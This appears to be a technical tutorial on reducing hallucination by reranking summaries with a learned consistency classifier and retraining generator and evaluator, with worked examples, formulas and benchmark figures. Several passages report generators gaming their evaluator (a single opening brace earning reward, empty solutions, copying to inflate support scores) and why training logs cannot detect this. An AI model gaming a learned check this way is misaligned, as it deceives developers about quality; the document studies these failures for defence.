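# Reranking Text with a Learned Consistency Classifier and Retraining Generator and Evaluator Together

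## The method in outline and the ideas it needs

A language model that summarizes a document or answers a question from a set of passages can write fluent claims that its source does not support. One family of methods for reducing such claims pairs a generator with an evaluator, a classifier trained to judge how well a source supports a text. The generator writes several candidate outputs for the same source, and the evaluator scores them and picks one. Developers may then train the generator on the picked outputs, retrain the evaluator on the updated generator's outputs, and repeat. Depending on the paper, the evaluator is called a discriminator, verifier, checker, detector or reward model.

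Summaries generated by the models of a few years ago very often contained unsupported claims. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators mark up one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, and more than 70% of the summaries contained something the article did not support. The problem has since shrunk but remains. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on five sets of questions. Between 2% and 40% of the sentences the models wrote in their own words lacked support in the passages, depending on the model and question set.

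### Four candidates for one source

Take an invented source of three sentences:

The Harwick town council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane swimming pool. Repairs to its roof would have cost £400,000. In March the council will decide whether to sell the site.

A generator proposes four summaries, and an evaluator scores each from 0 to 1 for support.

| | Candidate | Generator's log-probability | Evaluator's score |
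|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harwick council will close the Mill Lane pool and sell the site. | −4.1 | 0.12 |
| B | Harwick council has voted to close the Mill Lane swimming pool. | −4.6 | 0.97 |
| C | Harwick council will close the Mill Lane pool, which opened in 1964. | −5.0 | 0.31 |
| D | Harwick council will close the Mill Lane pool and decide in March whether to sell the site. | −6.3 | 0.95 |

Candidate A reads well and the generator ranks it first, but it is wrong, because the council has not decided on a sale. Even if the pool did open in 1964, as stated in candidate C, nothing in the source supports that date. Maynez and colleagues define hallucination only by whether the source supports the text, so A and C both contain hallucinations. They call the error in A "intrinsic" because it misrepresents material from the source, and the date in C "extrinsic" because it comes from somewhere else.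 *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses "faithfulness" for agreement with the source and "factuality" for agreement with the world.

It is debatable whether a true addition, like the date in C, does any harm. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept additions that are factual and improve the summary. But over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations they found were erroneous, which supports the stricter rule. The stricter rule is also more practical. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) recounts the argument that judging factuality requires an outside authority, whereas judging hallucination requires only a comparison with the evidence the model was supposed to use. An evaluator that sees the source and the output can make that comparison, but it cannot look up when a pool opened.

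The comparison tests for entailment. One text entails another when the second follows from the first. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of predicting this relation. A classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. With the source as the premise, B and D are labeled entailment, and a summary that put the vote on Thursday would be labeled contradiction. A and C are neutral because the source neither establishes nor rules out a sale or an opening in 1964. A neutral claim is still an error in a summary, as Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (2019), which reported the first experiment in reranking summaries by entailment.

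The generator's own ranking comes from a different quantity. A generator writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the source *x* and the text so far. The probability of a whole output *y* is the product of these, and in practice programs add logarithms instead:

log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | y₁, x) + … + log p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

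Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 have a joint probability of 0.36 and a log-probability of −1.02, which is the sum of their individual log-probabilities. Beam search uses this sum to look for probable outputs. It holds *k* partial outputs, extends each by every token in the vocabulary, keeps the *k* extensions with the highest sums, and repeats until all *k* are complete. It never returns to a discarded partial output, so it can miss the most probable sentence. Each added token also lowers the sum, which is part of why the long candidate D ranks last. The sum doesn't measure whether the claims are supported. A ranks above B only because the generator assigns it about 1.6 times the probability.

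Reranking uses the evaluator's score to replace or adjust that order. On the evaluator's score alone, B ranks first and D is a close second. If the system instead adds the logarithm of the evaluator's score to the log-probability, B still ranks first, but D falls to last, below both hallucinations. Neither rule takes into account that D is more informative than B.

### The loop and its three designs

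The whole procedure has four steps, of which two are optional.

```
Given: generator G, evaluator E, a collection of sources
For each round:
  1. Generate k candidates for each source with G.
  2. Score every candidate with E and pick the winners.
  3. (optional) Train G on the winners.
  4. (optional) Label some of G's new outputs and retrain E on them.
```

The choice of optional steps makes a large difference, but accounts of "using a classifier against hallucination" often don't distinguish between the resulting designs.

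Reranking without retraining stops after step 2. The generator and evaluator stay the same, the evaluator has to run for every output, and an evaluator mistake spoils only that output.

Retraining the generator against a fixed evaluator adds step 3. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, reranked beam-search candidates with a combination of automatic metrics, trained a new summarizer on the selected summaries, and used that summarizer to produce the training data for the next round. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used the score of a fixed NLI classifier directly as the summarizer's reward. In a recent medical example, *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), existing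 detectors flag unsupported statements, the model revises them, and the detectors' feedback is also used to train the model to prefer faithful summaries. Retraining gives a faster system than reranking because the finished generator can run without the evaluator. However, the evaluator's mistakes now enter the generator's weights, and the next round of training builds on them.

Retraining both models uses all four steps. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this for mathematics. Each training step first updates the generator on the evaluator's scores, then updates the evaluator on a pair of answers, one that a rule-based checker has matched to the known solution and one that an assistant model has deliberately corrupted. The labels for step 4 therefore come from outside the two models. Such labels are easier to get in mathematics than in summarization, so applying a result from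 one to the other requires further evidence.

Joint training can introduce new failures. *$V_1$* (2026), which trains a solution generator and a verifier together, describes an "empty solution loop". If the verifier is trained on pairs in which both solutions are wrong, the generator can start writing empty solutions, which the verifier easily recognizes and earns a high reward for rejecting. To avoid this, *$V_1$* trains the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct solution.

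Two published systems resemble these designs but have different aims. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020), in *Discriminative Adversarial Search for Abstractive Summarization*, retrained only the evaluator, in rounds, and it judged whether a person or a machine had written a text rather than whether the text was supported. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, retrained both models in alternation to produce a detector. They rewarded the generator for writing hallucinations that the detector usually misses, which makes it unsuitable for writing summaries.

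### How a score changes the generator

Step 3 is a form of fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. In the simplest version, the developers treat B as the correct summary of the Harwick article and adjust the generator to make B more probable. This version does not use candidates A, C and D.

A preference pair also uses one of the losers. It records that B is better than A, and training raises the probability of B relative to A. The usual algorithm is direct preference optimization (DPO), which can work from a stored file of pairs.

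Reinforcement learning needs no target text. The generator samples some outputs, each receives a score, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In GRPO, an algorithm that several of these papers use, each output's weight in the update is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the four Harwick candidates were such a group, the average score would be 0.59 and the weights would be about −1.2 for A, +1.0 for B, −0.7 for C and +1.0 for D.

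Because the generator will move towards anything that scores well, developers usually tether it to its starting point. The tether is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained generator π has moved from a reference model π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of [log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)] over outputs *y* that π writes

If training raises B's log-probability from −4.6 to −2.6, B contributes a difference of 2.0 to the average. Training maximizes the score minus β times this divergence, where β sets how strongly the generator is held near the reference model. This penalty is used because a generator that maximizes a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The reference is most often the model before reinforcement learning, though *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that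 an earlier checkpoint from the same training can also be used. Because the divergence measures only distance, the penalty is the same for a move towards better-supported claims as for an equally large move towards text that the evaluator wrongly scores highly.

### Two error rates, and ROUGE

An evaluator's false-accept rate is the share of inconsistent outputs it passes, and its false-reject rate is the share of consistent outputs it rejects. The two rates can differ widely, as Hong and colleagues found when they compared two checkers on 549 correct and 549 incorrect mathematical answers.

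| Checker | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (hand-written rules) | 15 of 549 (2.7%) | 204 of 549 (37.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B (language model) | 58 of 549 (10.6%) | 6 of 549 (1.1%) |

The language model is right far more often than the rules overall. The rules may still be better for choosing examples for the generator to imitate, because a false accept trains the generator on an error, while a false reject mostly just discards a good candidate. Hong and colleagues used the rules this way, to pick the correct answers on which they retrained their evaluator.

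Many of the papers also report ROUGE, which measures word overlap between an output and a reference text written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. ROUGE is a poor guide to hallucination. Suppose a journalist who knew more than the Harwick article reported had written the reference "Harwick council will close and sell the Mill Lane pool." Candidate A contains all ten of the reference's words, while candidate B, which the article fully supports, contains seven.

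References like that one are common in XSum, the collection of BBC articles used in much of this research. Raters working for Roit and colleagues judged that the article supported only 23.6% of a sample of its reference summaries. On a different news collection, Falke and colleagues found errors in 8% of one system's summaries and 25% of another's, even though the second system had higher ROUGE scores. A fall in ROUGE is therefore hard to interpret. Between the first and fifth rounds of retraining by Wan and colleagues, one automatic measure of unsupported content dropped from 58.8 to 45.9, while ROUGE-L dropped from 36.6 to 33.6. The later summaries may contain fewer of the hallucinations that the references share, or they may just be worse. The paper's human ratings cover the reranking methods but not the retrained summarizers, so we cannot tell from them which happened.

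### Why a rising score is not enough

It is hard to tell from such a loop's own measurements whether it reduces hallucination or only teaches the generator to satisfy the evaluator. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) explain why in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. If an evaluator accepts every correct output, its acceptance rate is the share of outputs that are correct plus the share that are wrong but accepted. Training raises this total, and the increase can come from either share.

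Suppose a generator writes 1,000 summaries, of which 700 are consistent and 300 contain a hallucination. The evaluator accepts all 700 consistent summaries and 30 of the hallucinated ones, for an acceptance rate of 73%. After some rounds of training, the generator writes 600 consistent summaries and 400 hallucinated ones, but 250 of the 400 now contain errors that the evaluator misses. Acceptance has risen to 85% while consistency has fallen from 70% to 60%. The evaluator's weights have not changed, but its false-accept rate has risen from 10% to 62.5% because that rate depends on which errors the generator makes. A false-accept rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the evaluator's reliability afterwards.

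Moya and colleagues also proved that more logging cannot solve this problem. Their proof compares a case in which every accepted output is correct with one in which some are wrong. The evaluator is the same and gives the same scores in both cases, so training runs the same way and leaves the same records. A monitor that uses only those records therefore cannot distinguish the two cases. The proof assumes a fixed evaluator and no other information about correctness, so the problem can still be addressed by having someone check a portion of the accepted outputs.

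Experiments show the same divergence between score and quality. When Hong and colleagues kept their evaluator fixed, its reward rose to nearly 1.0 while accuracy on a mathematics test collapsed. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that the reward from a trained verifier diverged from the judgments of GPT-4o, an independent judge, after about 450 training iterations. The generator had overfitted the evaluator in a crude way, by learning that it could pass with a single character such as an opening brace. Pham and colleagues found a less obvious case when training a generator to answer questions from passages. The share of supported sentences rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, while the answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and the rate at which they contained the right answer fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. The generator had taken a shortcut, mostly by copying from the passages, and every copied sentence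 counted as supported.

A rising classifier score can also reflect a real improvement, but human ratings were needed to show this for the largest model that Roit and colleagues trained. The share of its summaries passing the NLI classifier rose from 63.9% to 94.7%. Human raters, who read summaries of 100 articles and answered "no" at any slight deviation from the source, found that the share of supported summaries rose from 27.3% to 56.6%. The classifier greatly overestimated this share both times, but the improvement was roughly 30 points on either measure.

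## Choosing an evaluator and testing whether it can rank

To rerank well, an evaluator has to score consistent candidates above inconsistent ones for the same source. Benchmarks mostly measure how often a classifier correctly labels single claims from many different sources. An evaluator can do well on such a benchmark and still rerank badly, as happened in the first published experiment.

### From sentence pairs to a document score

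The NLI classifiers of 2019 compared one sentence with one other sentence, so Falke and colleagues needed a rule for scoring a whole summary against a whole article. For each summary sentence they took the highest entailment probability from any source sentence, and then averaged over the summary:

score(S) = (1/n) × Σⱼ max N(d, sⱼ), with the maximum over all source sentences d

Here s₁ to sₙ are the sentences of the summary S, and N(d, s) is the classifier's probability that d entails s. The formula takes a maximum because one supporting source sentence is enough, and an average because every summary sentence needs support.

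Suppose a summary of the Harwick article has two sentences: "The council voted to close the Mill Lane pool. It will sell the site." A classifier might return these probabilities:

| Source sentence | "voted to close" | "will sell the site" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the vote) | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 2 (the roof repairs) | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 3 (the decision in March) | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Highest | 0.96 | 0.28 |

The summary scores (0.96 + 0.28) / 2 = 0.62, and the low value in the second column points to the error.

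The formula fails when the support for one summary sentence is spread over several source sentences. Candidate D, "Harwick council will close the Mill Lane pool and decide in March whether to sell the site", takes its first half from source sentence 1 and its second half from sentence 3. Neither source sentence entails all of D, so the classifier might give it 0.40 at best. Candidate A, which wrongly reports the sale, is shorter and shares most of its words with sentence 1, so it might get 0.45 and outrank the supported summary. Pronouns cause the same problem. The article supports "Repairs to the pool's roof would have cost £400,000", but source sentence 2 mentions only "its roof", and only sentence 1 shows what "its" refers to.

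Averaging can also hide an error. A summary with four sentences at 0.98 and one invented sentence at 0.05 averages 0.79, which ranks it above a summary with five supported sentences at 0.78 each. Yet Falke and colleagues counted a summary as incorrect if any sentence in it was incorrect. Taking the minimum instead of the average would match that definition, but the score would depend on the classifier's lowest estimate alone. Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, tried the minimum in a related scoring method, found it very unstable and went back to the average.

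### The 2019 experiment

Falke and colleagues used a summarizer whose beam search gives unusually varied candidates. For each of 200 news articles from a validation set, they sampled five candidates from a beam of 100, and crowd workers labeled all 1,000 summaries. For 107 of the articles, the five included both a correct and an incorrect summary. The summary that the summarizer ranked highest was incorrect for 42.1% of those articles.

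They then reranked the five candidates with five NLI models. They also extracted 373 pairs of summary sentences, one correct and one incorrect, each pair with one source sentence on the same content. Testing on these pairs doesn't involve the document-level formula, so it measures only whether the classifier prefers the correct sentence.

| Ranking by | Incorrect top summary (107 articles) | Articles improved / worsened | Wrong order (373 pairs) |
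|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizer's own order | 42.1% | – | – |
| Decomposable attention | 51.4% | 13 / 23 | 42.6% |
| SSE | 45.8% | 18 / 22 | 37.3% |
| ESIM | 39.3% | 23 / 20 | 32.4% |
| InferSent | 38.3% | 24 / 20 | 41.3% |
| BERT | 28.0% | 25 / 10 | 35.9% |
| Crowd workers | – | – | 16.1% |

Only BERT, by far the newest and strongest of the five, improved the ranking substantially, and it still put an incorrect summary first for 30 articles that had a correct one available. Two models made the ranking worse. The decomposable attention model had 86% accuracy on its own NLI test set but reranked about as badly as a random order, which put an incorrect summary first 50.7% of the time. The order of the models also differs between the two test columns, since ESIM was best on the sentence pairs but only third on whole summaries.

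For the final test, the team had ESIM rerank all 100 beam candidates for each of 100 new articles. The share of incorrect top summaries rose from 26% to 29%. ESIM replaced an incorrect summary with a correct one 11 times and did the reverse 14 times. The team did not test BERT, the only model that had clearly helped on the validation articles, because it was not available when they ran this evaluation.

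The result is often read as evidence that entailment reranking does harm, but 11 against 14 is very weak evidence of anything. A sign test makes this precise. It ignores the 75 articles on which reranking changed nothing that matters and asks how surprising the split would be if each of the 25 changes were a coin toss:

p = 2 × [C(25,0) + C(25,1) + … + C(25,11)] / 2²⁵ ≈ 0.69

Coin tosses would give a split at least this uneven 69% of the time. The split would have had to be 18 to 7 or more extreme to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. ESIM's 23 against 20 on the validation articles could also easily be chance (p ≈ 0.76), so the test result doesn't contradict an earlier success. BERT's 25 against 10 is much stronger evidence (p ≈ 0.017). But BERT was the best of five models tried on the same articles, and the standard correction multiplies the p-value by five, to 0.08. The experiment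 therefore gives good reason to distrust the weaker classifiers, but it doesn't settle whether the stronger one is useful.

### Why accuracy on labels does not carry over to ranking

Part of the explanation is domain shift, since the five models were trained on general collections of sentence pairs and the summaries came from news. Another part is that NLI models often rely on word overlap. One article in the study reported that a house built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection a day after his death. An incorrect summary sentence stated that the house "was built for inspection". Nearly every word of that sentence appears in the article, and all five models gave it an entailment probability of at least 96%.

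BERT gave the correct alternative 99%, so it ordered this pair correctly even though, as a yes-or-no classifier, it would have passed both sentences. An evaluator can also classify well but rank badly. Suppose that for half of the sources three candidates in four are consistent, and for the other half only one in four is. An evaluator that gives 0.9 to every candidate from an easy source and 0.1 to every candidate from a hard one labels 75% of the candidates correctly. But it gives all four candidates for a source the same score, so choosing by score is no better than choosing at random. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) makes the same point about large models as judges. A judge can show good agreement over a whole dataset but be unable to rank the answers to a single prompt, which is what picking the best answer requires.

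Goyal and Durrett trained ELECTRA, a language model of about BERT's size, on the NLI collection MultiNLI and tested it at intervals on the 373 sentence pairs. Its NLI accuracy rose steadily while its ranking accuracy rose and fell. At its best, it ranked more accurately than their proposed evaluator ever did, but the version with the highest NLI accuracy was not the one that ranked best. Differences between teams also suggest that the two accuracies are not closely tied. On the same 373 pairs, BERT trained on MultiNLI ordered 64.1% correctly for Falke and colleagues and 72.3% for Goyal and Durrett.

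The evaluator that Goyal and Durrett proposed scores dependency arcs, which are grammatical links between two words, instead of whole sentences. A parser splits each sentence into arcs. In "Harwick council will sell the site", one arc marks "council" as the subject of "sell" and another marks "site" as its object. The evaluator estimates whether the source entails each arc's relation, then averages the arc scores to score the sentence. Low-scoring arcs also show where the error is. The evaluator ordered 83.6% of the 373 pairs correctly, against 82.0% for ELECTRA on whole sentences, a difference of six pairs. When both approaches were trained on the same sentences, the arc approach led by about ten points. On a second test, which used paraphrases instead of summaries, both scored 79.0%. The score covers only what a sentence contains, which is a problem for reranking because a fragment that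 omits everything important can score very well.

Harder training data helped as well. Adversarial NLI is a dataset collected in rounds. In each round, people write examples that the current model gets wrong, and developers then retrain the model on them. In *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models*, Barrantes and Herudek (2020) added this data to the training of three models and tested them on the same pairs. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 75.3% for BERT, from 78.6% to 82.6% for RoBERTa and from 79.4% to 81.0% for XLNet. The largest gain amounts to 15 pairs. About two thirds of RoBERTa's remaining errors were near-ties, but a few were confident mistakes. In one, a man named Saleh had described a militant who appears in beheading videos, and the model gave a much higher score to the summary that said Saleh himself appears in them.

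These results are mainly of historical interest. By 2020, the best models scored within two points of the crowd workers' 83.9% on the 373 pairs, so that test can no longer distinguish good evaluators from very good ones.

### The evaluators available now

Most current evaluators read the whole source together with the text they judge, so they don't need the sentence-by-sentence maximum. They differ in training, cost and how much text they judge at a time.

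The evaluators that need the least compute are small checkers trained on synthetic errors. A large model writes supported and unsupported claims about a set of documents, and a small model learns to tell them apart. The best known is MiniCheck, which judges one sentence at a time. Pham and colleagues used its 7-billion-parameter version as a training reward and held out a smaller MiniCheck model for measurement. In a typical example, *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.3-70B write one claim for each of 86,024 web documents. Half the claims were supported, a quarter contradicted the document and a quarter added something to it. They then discarded examples on which other large models disagreed and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the rest.

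How well such a checker works depends on how realistic its synthetic errors are. Goyal and Durrett trained one version of their evaluator on sentences with randomly swapped words. It labeled 98.5% of arcs correctly in new sentences of that type, but only 29.6% in sentences where a valid synonym had replaced a word. It had learned to treat almost any change of wording as an error. A reranker using it would favor candidates that copy the source.

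The standard benchmark for comparing checkers is LLM-AggreFact, which has 29,320 test claims from 11 human-labeled datasets. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims that it catches, so guessing scores 50%. In the results collected by Bergeron and colleagues, MiniCheck-7B scores 77.4%, GPT-4o 75.9%, and their own HalluGuard 75.7%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the top published model on the leaderboard on November 15, 2026, nimble-v4-max, scored 79.5%. GauntletScore, a system that combines three commercial models and that Hobbs and Hinson sell, also scored 79.5%. Their 95% interval is about two points wide, as large as the whole improvement over MiniCheck-7B.

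Errors in the benchmark's labels may account for part of this plateau. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, cite an audit that classified 9.1% of the examples in LLM-AggreFact and a second benchmark as ambiguous and 6.6% as mislabeled. The checkers' scores differ more on the cleaned version. Macro-F1, another average over the two labels, is 80.7 for MiniCheck, 86.1 for GPT-5.2 and 86.4 for FaithLens, an 8-billion-parameter checker that also explains its verdicts. Checking 1,200 examples cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

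#### Checking claim by claim

A checker can also judge each claim in an output separately. It would pass both claims in candidate D, the closure and the coming decision. In candidate A, it would pass the closure and reject the sale. Small checkers handle such short claims well. On about 3,000 human-labeled claims from biographies, *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) measured 83.1% accuracy for a small MiniCheck model and 84.3% for GPT-4o. Labeling every claim as supported would have given 57.4%.

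Whether splitting improves accuracy depends on how long the text is. Most claims in the benchmark are already short, and when Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 split them into single facts, the scores of ten evaluators changed by less than a point. Splitting mattered more in the part that most resembles summary reranking, where the checker compares a summary of several sentences with a full news article. There, one of the models inside GauntletScore caught 21 of 57 unsupported summaries when it read each summary whole, while the full system caught 33. According to Hobbs and Hinson, reading one sentence at a time accounted for eight of the 15 summaries that only the full system judged correctly. But the full system was also stricter with claims from Wikipedia, where it rejected 29% of the supported ones, compared with 12% for the same model alone.

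Requiring an output to pass on every claim also gets stricter as the number of claims grows. Suppose a checker passes 89% of supported claims and catches 67% of unsupported ones, roughly the averages for that single model, and its errors are independent. A fully supported summary then passes 79% of the time if it has two claims (0.89²), but only 56% if it has five (0.89⁵). A five-claim summary with one hallucination passes 21% of the time (0.33 × 0.89⁴). The rule catches more errors than the checker does on single claims, but it also favors candidates that make fewer claims.

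#### Large models and decision models as judges

A general-purpose model needs no special training to judge whether a source supports a claim if the prompt contains both and defines support. Since 2026, developers have also been able to use decision models, which choose from a fixed list and give a probability for each option instead of generating text. Their makers sell them as cheaper judges. Two comparisons from October 2026 show that a single accuracy figure is little help in assessing either type. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 2,675 whole responses to tasks with a source text. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) used 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact.

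| Test | Evaluator | Balanced accuracy | False accepts | False rejects | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Decider (decision model) | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% | $0.03 |
| | Jev (decision model) | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% | $0.08 |
| | GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% | $4.10 |
| Do Rosario and Atef | Jev (decision model) | 73.3% | 23.2% | 18.2% | $0.05 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 73.8% | 14.1% | 26.6% | $8.93 |

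Within each test, the evaluators have nearly the same balanced accuracy, but Decider passes five times as many hallucinated responses as GPT-6 Sol. At the threshold used, where anything above 50% counts as support, GPT-6 Sol looks much better for choosing training examples, because a false accept does more damage there than a false reject. Developers can raise that threshold, which would change these rates. When Do Rosario and Atef kept only Jev's most confident verdicts, about 35% of the claims, the false-accept rate among them fell to 2.1%. A loop that generates many candidates can discard most of them, although those it keeps may be mostly easy cases.

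Ranking needs finer scores than filtering. In this test, GPT-6 Astra's interface returned only a verdict, without probabilities, so Astra could not order two candidates that both passed. Jev gave probabilities to two decimal places, and 86 of the 495 claims tied at exactly zero. Jev still ranked claims well overall, scoring a random supported claim above a random unsupported one about 87% of the time. But most of those comparisons were between claims about different sources, so the figure does not measure how well Jev would order four summaries of one article.

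Cost matters more in a loop than in a single check. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* points out that a checker has to run once for every sentence, and that verifying a response with a large model can cost over ten times as much as writing it. One round over 10,000 sources, with eight four-sentence candidates per source, needs 320,000 checks. At the prices Do Rosario and Atef paid, those checks would cost about $15 with Jev and $2,860 with GPT-6 Astra.

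The cheap evaluators are weakest when they have to work out whether a claim is supported. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found that Jev came within three points of GPT-6 where the judge could read the verdict directly from the text, but fell further behind on mathematics, code and logic, where it had to reason. Domain shift also remains a problem. MiniCheck-7B reached only 58.6% accuracy on a set of financial claims, and *FISCAL* (2025) raised this to 62.6% by training it further on synthetic financial examples. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found a different weakness in large models. They have difficulty with statements that are correct but absent from the source, because the statements match what the model already knows. If the Mill Lane pool did open in 1964, a model that knows this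 may well pass candidate C. Because evaluators have different weaknesses, some developers combine several of them, and the resulting composite scores are best considered as part of choosing a reranking rule.

### Testing an evaluator on the generator's own candidates

None of these benchmarks measures the ability that reranking depends on, so developers have to test it themselves. The 2019 validation set is still a good example to follow.

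1. Take several hundred sources of the kind that the system will handle, and generate candidates with the same settings as in the loop.
2. Have people label every candidate against its source without seeing the evaluator's scores. In the study by Falke and colleagues, agreement between merged crowd labels and expert labels was already substantial with three workers per summary and stopped improving at nine.
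3. Set aside the sources whose candidates all have the same label, and note how many there are. No evaluator can improve or spoil the choice on those.
4. Score the candidates for the remaining sources, and compute how often the top-scoring candidate is consistent. Compare this with the generator's own first choice and with a random choice.
5. For each source, also compute the share of correctly ordered pairs, and average it over the sources.

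The last measure is

ranking accuracy = (pairs in which the consistent candidate scores higher + ½ × ties) / all pairs of one consistent and one inconsistent candidate

For the Harwick article, B and D are consistent and A and C are not, which makes four pairs of one consistent and one inconsistent candidate. The evaluator in the first section gave B and D 0.97 and 0.95, and A and C 0.12 and 0.31, so it orders all four pairs correctly. If the sentence-maximum formula gave A 0.45, B 0.97, C 0.38 and D 0.40, it would put A above D and order three of the four pairs correctly. Both evaluators rank B first, so they are equally good for a system that uses only the winner. The first is better for training on preference pairs, because the second could teach the generator to prefer A to D.

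This test needs more sources when the generator rarely hallucinates. If 5% of its outputs are inconsistent and the errors are independent, only about 23% of sources will have both consistent and inconsistent outputs among five candidates, which leaves 45 usable sources out of 200. In practice, candidates for the same source tend to share errors, so even fewer sources are usable. Choosing harder sources helps, as long as they resemble the ones the system will work on.

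If an evaluator fixes three top choices for every two it spoils, a sign test needs roughly 200 sources on which reranking changes the outcome to detect the improvement with 80% probability. BERT changed the outcome on 35 of the 107 validation articles, and at that rate 200 changes would take about 600 articles with mixed candidates. Ranking accuracy uses more of the labels and can detect smaller differences, but pairs from the same source are not independent, so its margin of error should come from resampling whole sources.

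Developers should also choose the evaluator, its saved version and its threshold on one part of the labeled sources and report results on another. In the study by Do Rosario and Atef, a system that passed Jev's less confident cases to GPT-6 Astra scored 75.8% when they tuned its threshold on the same claims they scored, and 74.1% when they tuned it on different claims. That 1.7-point difference is more than three times the gap between the two models. Developers can use the same labels to estimate the evaluator's false-accept and false-reject rates and correct later measurements of hallucination. Those rates shift as the generator trains, so developers should retest the evaluator on new candidates after each round.

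## Reranking the generator's candidates

Developers with an evaluator that ranks well still have to choose how many candidates to generate, whether to use beam search or sampling, whether to include the generator's own score in the ranking, and whether to rerank finished outputs or use the evaluator to guide the search. The possible gain depends on how often the generator is already right and on the evaluator's two error rates.

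### What selection can gain

Suppose that a share p of the candidates is consistent and that the evaluator passes or rejects each one separately. Call the share of consistent candidates it passes TPR, for true positive rate, and its false-accept rate FPR. Then p·TPR of all candidates are consistent and pass, while (1 − p)·FPR are inconsistent and pass anyway, so

P(consistent | passed) = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

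Suppose half the candidates are consistent (p = 0.5), and the classifier passes 90% of the consistent ones (TPR = 0.9) and 20% of the hallucinated ones (FPR = 0.2). The consistent share of the passed candidates is then 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82, so choosing among them cuts the share of hallucinated outputs from 50% to 18%.

The formula is simpler when written in odds. Passing the classifier multiplies the odds that a candidate is consistent by TPR/FPR, which is 4.5 here. Halving the FPR would raise that ratio to 9, while a perfect TPR would raise it only to 5.

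| Share consistent before selection | TPR 0.9, FPR 0.2 | TPR 1.0, FPR 0.2 | TPR 0.9, FPR 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 36% | 67% |
| 50% | 82% | 83% | 95% |
| 90% | 98% | 98% | 99% |

### How many candidates to generate

The number of candidates, n, does not appear in the formula. Generating more of them only makes it likelier that at least one passes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyzes a system that outputs a random passed candidate, or nothing if none passes. If s is the share of candidates that pass and the candidates are independent, then

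P(consistent output) = (p·TPR / s) × [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ]

In the example, s is 0.55, so the chance of a consistent output is 45% with one candidate, 65% with two, 78% with four and 82% with ten. It stays at 82% with more than ten, even though a pool of ten contains a consistent candidate 99.9% of the time.

The ceiling is lower when some sources are harder than others. Suppose 90% of the candidates are consistent for half of the sources, and 10% are for the other half. The average is still 50%, but with the same evaluator the ceiling is 98% on the easy sources and 33% on the hard ones, or about 65% overall.

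Suppose the system generates one candidate at a time and stops at the first that passes. Of the outputs that pass on the first attempt, 82% are consistent. This falls to 60% on the second attempt and 43% on the third, because most sources that reach later attempts are hard. If a hallucinated output does as much harm as a consistent one does good, the system should stop after two failed attempts.

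Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming. They generated 200 solutions per task, took the first that passed a benchmark's basic tests, and used a larger set of hidden tests to check whether it was correct. A correct solution earned 1 point, and a false accept lost between 0 and 8. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it could be zero for weak models when errors were heavily penalized. Weaker models also had more false accepts among their passing solutions, as the selection formula predicts for a lower p. Test suites are very different evaluators from entailment classifiers, but the argument applies to any evaluator with a false-accept rate above zero.

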